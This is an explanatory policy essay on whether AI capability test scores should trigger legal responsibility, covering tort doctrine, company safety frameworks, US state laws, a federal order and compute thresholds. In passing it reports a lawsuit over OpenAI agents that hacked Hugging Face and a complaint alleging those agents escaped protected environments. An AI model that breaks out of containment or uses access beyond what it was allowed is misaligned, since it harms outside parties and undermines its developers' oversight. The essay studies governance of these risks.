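# Capability Tests as Legal Triggers for Responsibility for AI Harms

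## What capability tests are and how law assigns responsibility

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Developers and government institutes test for abilities that could cause serious damage, such as finding software flaws, giving expert help in biology and acting for long periods without supervision. Many developers set a level of ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and promise extra precautions once a model reaches it. A legal trigger is stronger than such a threshold because it is a fact that brings about a legal consequence, such as a duty to report, a presumption of fault or liability for damage. Whether a test score can soundly serve as a legal trigger is still mostly unsettled.

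Suppose a model scores above a preset line on a test of how well it can break into computer networks, and its developer releases it. Months later, a user with little skill builds a computer worm with the model's help, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage to businesses that never dealt with the developer. The user ought to pay, but nobody can find him. Should the developer pay instead, and should that depend on the test score?

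The story, except for the test score, comes from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In their version, the developer neither checked the model carefully for misuse nor added reasonable safeguards, and they think it plausible that existing US law would hold it liable. A high score complicates the case because it means the developer had a warning, but also that it ran the test, as a careful company would.

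In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over a hack by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, but experts doubt that US law covers agents that go wrong on their own.

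### Ability, propensity, risk and harm

An ability is what a model can do. A propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. In a standard model of ability, the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the model's level of ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

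$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of a good range, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is shaped like a hill. For example, a model might have to choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and a model can miss it by taking too little or too much risk. Removing the upper limit turns the second formula back into the first.

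A single legal threshold makes sense for ability, which runs from less to more, but a rule about a propensity would often need both a lower and an upper limit. A rule about ability alone also leaves out information that helps predict behavior. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models toward one tendency or its opposite, ability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either did alone. For example, of two models that can break into a network, one may almost always refuse to do so while the other does it unasked.

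Measuring propensities is a younger craft. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released test items for 28 of them, each written by one language model to have a particular good range. A second model, asked to work out the range from the item, got both ends exactly right 30.5% of the time and came within one step at both ends 83.2% of the time. (That was a check on the items, and no AI system's propensities were under test.)

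*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Testers observe only performance, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did too little to bring it out.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation, for example, has a risk threshold of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly as reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to set capability thresholds with acceptable risk in mind, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds because capability is easier to test. They call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk,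 since danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Their advice concerns when a company should add safeguards, and the question of who pays for harm afterward needs a separate argument.

A suit for damages normally starts with harm, the loss someone actually suffers. That harm need not come from an ability that a safety test would flag. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan imagines a model that merely makes sending e-mail much more efficient, and so helps a criminal spread malware to many more computers.

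### Who might pay

A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts someone else's model to use, often after altering it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly trains a developer's model further to diagnose rare diseases. If this leads to a wrong diagnosis, the university may properly be liable, but he finds it hard to believe that a court would also hold the original developer strictly liable.

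Professional users have their own duties. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) points out that a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool wrote the draft. Victims may be customers, but the worm's victims are strangers who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

Some of these parties are insured. An ordinary commercial liability policy might cover an injury caused by an AI agent built into a physical product, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Insurers can also charge careless companies more, though van der Merwe and colleagues report that some scholars think insurers' power to monitor and influence their customers' conduct is overstated.

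### The basic rules

In the United States, these disputes fall mostly under tort law, the largely judge-made rules by which injured people sue for compensation. How those rules apply to AI is partly uncertain. When the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project began in 2024, its reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said there was not yet enough case law to restate.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under one formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as debated, someone is negligent when the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the burden of avoiding it ($P \times L > B$). Suppose a filter that blocks requests for attack code costs 1 million dollars, and leaving it out adds a 2% chance of a 100-million-dollar loss. The expected loss is 2 million dollars, so a reasonable company installs the filter.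 A high score on a cyber capability test raises the estimate of $P$, so it already matters to negligence even without a statute that names a threshold.

Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. But under settled doctrine, a consumer defrauded by a careless developer's sales agent has no negligence claim against the developer, because the duty of care seldom extends to purely financial loss. Misuse by a third party can also defeat a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which such misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Some courts, however, have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so different states could well decide the worm case differently.

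Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add activities to this category, and they typically decline to apply the rule to manufacturers of dangerous objects that are no longer under their control.

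Product liability, the law of defective products, mixes strict liability and negligence. Liability is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item is made incorrectly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the law on design and warning defects has moved toward negligence, so the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, product liability also doesn't cover damage a model does while its developer is still using it internally. That limit matters for the Hugging Face hack because Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate suit against five AI companies, alleges that the agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI.

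Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for wrongs an employee commits on the job. Some scholars would treat the developer or user as the employer and the AI as the employee. Ramakrishnan objects that this could distort safety decisions. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious hacking requests, or it might check users' identities before giving them access to a model that complies. Only the refusals make the *model* look careful, so the rule rewards them even where identity checks would prevent more harm.

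These rules apply after harm has occurred, but legislatures can also impose duties that apply beforehand, such as duties to test a model, publish a safety plan or report incidents. These duties also affect lawsuits, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance helps a defendant less, because it is only evidence of care unless the legislature provides otherwise.

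### Which way responsibility can move

Some legal changes shift responsibility to the developer without depending on a capability test. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

Responsibility can also shift from the developer to a deployer or a professional. A safe harbor does part of this by protecting those who meet stated conditions. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers who complied with third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The loss then falls on someone else, possibly the victim. Tests of a model's competence, rather than its danger, could matter here. Under present law, responsibility depends on how far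 the user controls the output and how far the developer can foresee harm, according to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). A person who drafts a contract with a chatbot and edits it closely is in control and is responsible for the errors. That reasoning weakens as models become able to do more unsupervised, so a high autonomy score might be a reason to move responsibility back to the developer.

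A third possibility is to keep the same defendant and change the rule from negligence to strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* favors this because current law requires victims to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan discusses and rejects a narrower version, which would limit strict liability to harm from "abnormally dangerous capabilities", such as designing new pathogens without human help. This version would need only a test and a numerical threshold to become a capability trigger. His main worry is that developers would bear all the costs of a useful capability while others enjoyed much of the benefit, and so would withhold capabilities that society is better off having.

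A Rhode Island bill of 2025, S0358, combined several of these approaches. Developers would pay for injuries to non-users whenever the AI's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developers had taken considerable care. The bill also contained a rebuttable presumption that the AI had whatever mental state the claim required, meaning that the law would assume this unless the other side disproved it. Other proposals go much further and would make the AI system itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

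### The argument for capability triggers

The argument runs roughly as follows. A test finds that a model has some ability, the ability makes the model dangerous or competent enough to justify a different division of responsibility, and so the law should change the division once the score crosses a set line. It depends on five premises:

- Validity: the test measures the ability it names. Success on practice exercises has to indicate something about attacks on real, defended networks.
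- Relevance: that ability tracks the danger or competence that justifies the shift.
- Resistance: no one can cheaply change the score without changing the ability. A developer that would owe more above the line has a reason to test half-heartedly.
- Line: a fixed threshold works better than case-by-case judgment.
- Fit: the burden lands on someone able to prevent the harm or pay for it.

Each premise needs stronger support when a wrong score would have more serious consequences. Making a company file one unnecessary report does little harm, but the test must be far more reliable if a wrong score could make the company strictly liable for a catastrophe or excuse it from liability for one.

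The premises can also fail separately. A valid cyber test might lose its relevance as models spread. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can attack networks, releasing another one openly may help defenders more than attackers. He also doubts the Line premise. Running a long attack on critical infrastructure, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much serious harm each is expected to cause, which a court already considers when weighing negligence.

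An accurate test score can still trigger liability for a party that cannot pay for the harm. The developer of the worm-writing model could have added safeguards and can probably cover a loss in the millions. But damages cannot take more than a defendant owns, so the threat of them deters too little when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. An AI system held liable in its own name would have nothing to pay with unless the law also required someone to fund or insure it.

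## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and in law

AI companies first set capability thresholds in voluntary safety policies, and lawmakers later based statutes on those policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the policies as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Companies choose which capabilities to test for, how to test for them and what exceptions to allow in their own policies, and most of the new laws leave those choices to them.

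### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could cause severe harm. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cyberattacks, OpenAI is concerned that a model could remove the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, letting them attack on a much larger scale.

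OpenAI then describes two levels of ability that would make the threat real. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected systems that society depends on. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

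OpenAI describes these levels in words, so it needs tests to judge whether a model has reached one. It runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance that would suggest the model may have reached the level. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since somebody may find better tools later. If the scores are inconclusive, expert testers or longer experiments can provide more evidence.

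When a model reaches High, OpenAI has to secure it against theft and protect it against misuse before release. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient, its stated response is to "halt further development". To decide whether a model has reached a level, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which company leaders accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees them. A statute that adopted OpenAI's High threshold would therefore depend on the company's judgment about whether a model had reached it, because no test score settles the question alone.

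Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows similar steps but adds an alert threshold. A model reaches the main cyber threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI. DeepMind sets the alert threshold slightly lower, in case a model crosses the main threshold between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the main one and draws up a response. If DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by updating the alert threshold.

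Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names no fixed tests. One of its thresholds covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible way to run a safety program when tests go out of date quickly, but it gives a court little to apply.

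### Ability, risk and use

The companies mostly call their thresholds capability thresholds, but under Koessler and colleagues' distinction between capability and risk, several depend partly on something other than capability. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is a capability threshold, since testers can check it in a controlled environment. Google DeepMind's cyber level is partly a risk threshold because it depends on "expected harm". If hospitals and banks patched their software much faster, a model could fall below that level without changing. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals differ from what their developers intended) depends partly on how the systems are used, including how heavily people rely on them and what sensitive assets they can reach.

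A threshold based only on ability is easier to test, which supports the Validity premise, while one based on harm or use stays closer to whatever would justify a new duty, which supports the Relevance premise. A legislature could follow Koessler and colleagues' advice to companies and derive the ability threshold from an acceptable level of risk. But it would have to redo that work whenever defenses improved or similar models spread, and legislatures act slowly.

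Companies also set different thresholds for what sounds like the same ability. All three companies watch for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could produce other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
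| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than 5 times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, Risk Reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind (lower of two levels) | AI whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates | Stronger protection against theft, and a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

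Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the efficiency, for a combined 9-fold gain, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain ($9^2$). If AI tripled the pace, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would not have met its fivefold test (although its model might still count as a superhuman researcher). A law that holds each company to its own framework could therefore impose different duties on two companies whose models are equally capable.

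### Acting on doubt

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its testing was inconclusive about whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. At the time, crossing that threshold required a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic applied the package anyway, explaining in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. Anthropic has since promised to keep the protections at least as strong. They include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and tighter security.

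Doubt was a good enough reason to act because waiting could have done much more harm than taking unnecessary precautions. If the model lacked the ability, Anthropic spent money on security and got in the way of some legitimate biologists. If it had the ability and Anthropic had waited for proof, the delay might have helped someone make a weapon. The same reasoning supports a legal duty to take precautions, but it doesn't carry over to damages, where the person suing normally has to prove the case. A court that took the ASL-3 decision as an admission of dangerous ability would misread it and give other companies a reason to wait for proof.

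OpenAI was in the same position with cyberattacks in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its coming model, Astra. It paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a private replacement built from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety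 overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3.

This sequence is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI had written that it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did hold back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools. It restarted the large run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but its September announcements refer to neither a revised version nor a published Critical standard. The company could argue that it specified the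 safeguards by building them and that the delays counted as the promised halt. That may be right, but outsiders have no written standard to check it against.

### Exceptions and revisions

The frameworks also let companies weaken their safeguards when competitors have weaker ones. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, and it can accept weaker security than it recommends if others apply the same level to similar models.

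The reasoning is that a company prevents little harm by withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere. Courts have been less willing to accept this kind of argument in tort cases. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radio receivers, even though most tugs lacked them, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. So a company that relaxed its safeguards under one of these clauses could be negligent even if it followed its own framework.

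Anthropic has loosened its policy more than once. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In 2024 Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards. On May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that the threat at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that only a few employees would be able to steal a model.

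The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It declined to commit to the recommendations on its own, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Other revisions added obligations, including the new Risk Reports. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company can ask for an outside review of these reports.

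In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the revision, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only made up for the loss of other sources of progress and the overall pace stayed the same, however much of the work the AI was doing. This is defensible because it wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, which it admits has been hard to define in measurable terms. For law, though, the revision shows how much can depend on a definition that the regulated company can quickly rewrite.

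### State laws and the European code

State laws now make some of these promises legal duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers mainly on the basis of computing power and revenue. SB 53, for instance, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Capability matters only once a developer is covered. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets these thresholds itself, and California can fine it for failing to follow its framework.

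SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The maximum fine is 1 million dollars for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the 500-million-dollar revenue threshold. Only California's attorney general can sue for the California fines, and the businesses that the worm damaged in the earlier example would get none of the money.

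*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed its own policy's procedures. Such a review can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but not whether the company set its capability threshold in the right place.

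The framework that legally binds a company may also not be its best-known one. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI has likewise published a second document, and OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than 1 billion dollars in damage, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. Separate documents make sense given that gap, but they might leave a state unable to enforce a promise such as OpenAI's "halt".

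The main argument for letting companies write the thresholds is that they can update them faster than legislatures can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and a threshold written into statute would probably have been out of date for most of that time.

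The European Union gives companies somewhat more direction. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations belong in that group. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, each provider sets its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as propensities. At least one tier must be one that the provider's model has not yet reached. The code also names four risks that every signatory must address: cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has tiers for exactly these four, whereas its Preparedness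 Framework leaves out persuasion. A provider still decides where each tier begins, but it can't omit a named risk on the grounds that the risk is implausible.

### A federal threshold

The US government has tried a different design, in which an agency sets one threshold for all developers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because this threshold is based on capability itself, a developer can't avoid it by building an equally capable model with less computing power.

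Crossing the threshold has very few consequences, at least on paper. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

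On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

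That argument is compatible with section 3(c), which limits only what officials may do under section 3. A later clause of the Federal Register text preserves the powers that agencies already have, including those over exports. A developer that knows the Commerce Department can force it to withdraw a model after release has good reason to seek approval beforehand, whether or not anyone calls this a license. But one forced withdrawal and one request are weak evidence for a *system*, which would need some regular way of getting permission. The withdrawal, the strongest federal action against a model in 2026, probably didn't depend on the NSA's capability threshold, because the agencies had until August 1 to develop the test.

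### Secret and self-written thresholds

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is to keep the rules secret from the people who must follow them, and another is to change them so often that nobody can plan around them. The NSA's threshold has the problem of secrecy and company frameworks have the problem of frequent change, though both can be defended.

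If developers can see the test exercises, their models may learn the answers, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, and a published list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. These risks justify keeping only the exercises secret, so the government could still publish which abilities it tests, roughly how good a model has to be, and how a developer can dispute the result. Conner reported that, as of mid-October 2026, the administration had not released the framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

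A developer that takes part gets some notice, since it can ask whether its model is covered. But under the Federal Register text, officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. That may be tolerable while participation is voluntary, but it would be much less so if money depended on whether a model was covered. If a state made developers strictly liable for damage by covered frontier models, for example, the worm's victims would have to show that the model exceeded the threshold without being able to see the threshold or obtain the test results. A developer that disagreed with the NSA would have trouble proving that its model was below the threshold.

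A company that writes its own capability thresholds knows the rules that bind it, but outsiders have reason to worry. The Michael Dukakis Institute accepts that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about Astra, but objects that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It proposes a registry of which systems have crossed significant thresholds and on what evidence. Similar complaints predate Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found that it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the company's 2026 update but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

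Legal enforcement makes a published promise harder to ignore, but it also exposes a company with precise, strict thresholds to more possible violations than one with vague thresholds. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A regulator could at least hold the company to the version in force when the test results came in, so that it can't change its thresholds after seeing them. An outside judge is still needed to assess whether the thresholds were adequate in the first place. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

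## Computing power and other stand-ins for capability

A legislature that doesn't want to depend on a company's judgment of its own model can use a measure that is less open to interpretation. EU and state laws already do this with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Compute isn't harmful in itself, so a threshold based on it makes sense only while compute is a good stand-in for what models can do.

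### Why lawmakers count calculations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the practical case for using compute. A developer has to plan and pay for a training run in advance, so it can estimate the compute before the model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model. The estimate also costs little, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold does not apply to most universities and small firms.

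Compute also correlates with capability. As developers add compute, a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text) falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures could do more harm.

The usual estimate of training compute comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues:

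$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about 4 more per parameter. These operations are counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations).

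For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

which is below the EU threshold of $10^{25}$. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens it is about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, which is above. (These are roughly the figures for two of the Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024.) For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach the EU threshold, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

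Choosing the wrong $N$ in the formula can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ if $N$ is 37 billion and $6 \times 10^{25}$ if $N$ is 671 billion. The lower result is correct because $N$ should count only the parameters used for each token.

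The compute total also depends on which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024, later training usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Later training is also awkward to measure because downstream companies repeat it many times. The AI Act's recital 111 also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

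### The European presumption

The AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has them. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

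When giving that notice, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its status. Although the presumption concerns capability, the Act words the rebuttal in terms of risk, so a provider could try to show either that its model is weak for its size or that it is strong only in some harmless respect.

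The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption missed, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria it should consider, listed in Annex XIII, include parameters, data and compute, but also benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after a designation. The Commission can change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

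The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as they improve, but the threshold stays at $10^{25}$ until the Commission changes it. This mismatch will grow with time. A model just above the threshold was near the frontier when EU negotiators settled on the number in December 2023. In 2026 it may be far behind, and its provider would have a good argument for an exception that the drafters expected to be rare.

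California's threshold of $10^{26}$ is ten times higher and matches the one that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set in 2023 for reports to the federal government. The 405-billion-parameter model above falls under the EU presumption but not under SB 53. Heim and Koessler report that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so they take some 20 months to grow tenfold. The two laws differ more in how they handle mistakes. SB 53 gives a developer no way to show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and gives officials no power to add a dangerous model below it. A state department reviews the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A rigid threshold is easier to defend in SB 53 than in a liability rule, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

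### A filter, and what gets past it

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. When a model crosses one, the regulator should be alerted and the company should have to study the model's risks. Capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Until they do, compute could justify precautions, provided the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

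Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. Small models often overtake larger ones within months. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier, with about a fifth of the compute by the $6ND$ estimate. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict when a particular ability will appear. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. If governments use compute at all, she would prefer a threshold that moves with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

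Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misses the purpose of the thresholds, since existing rules mostly use them to decide who must report and test. This is a fair answer to the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, but a weaker one to the objection that the thresholds go out of date, because even a first filter has to catch dangerous models. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

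The drift has been fast. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, the compute needed after $t$ months would be

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

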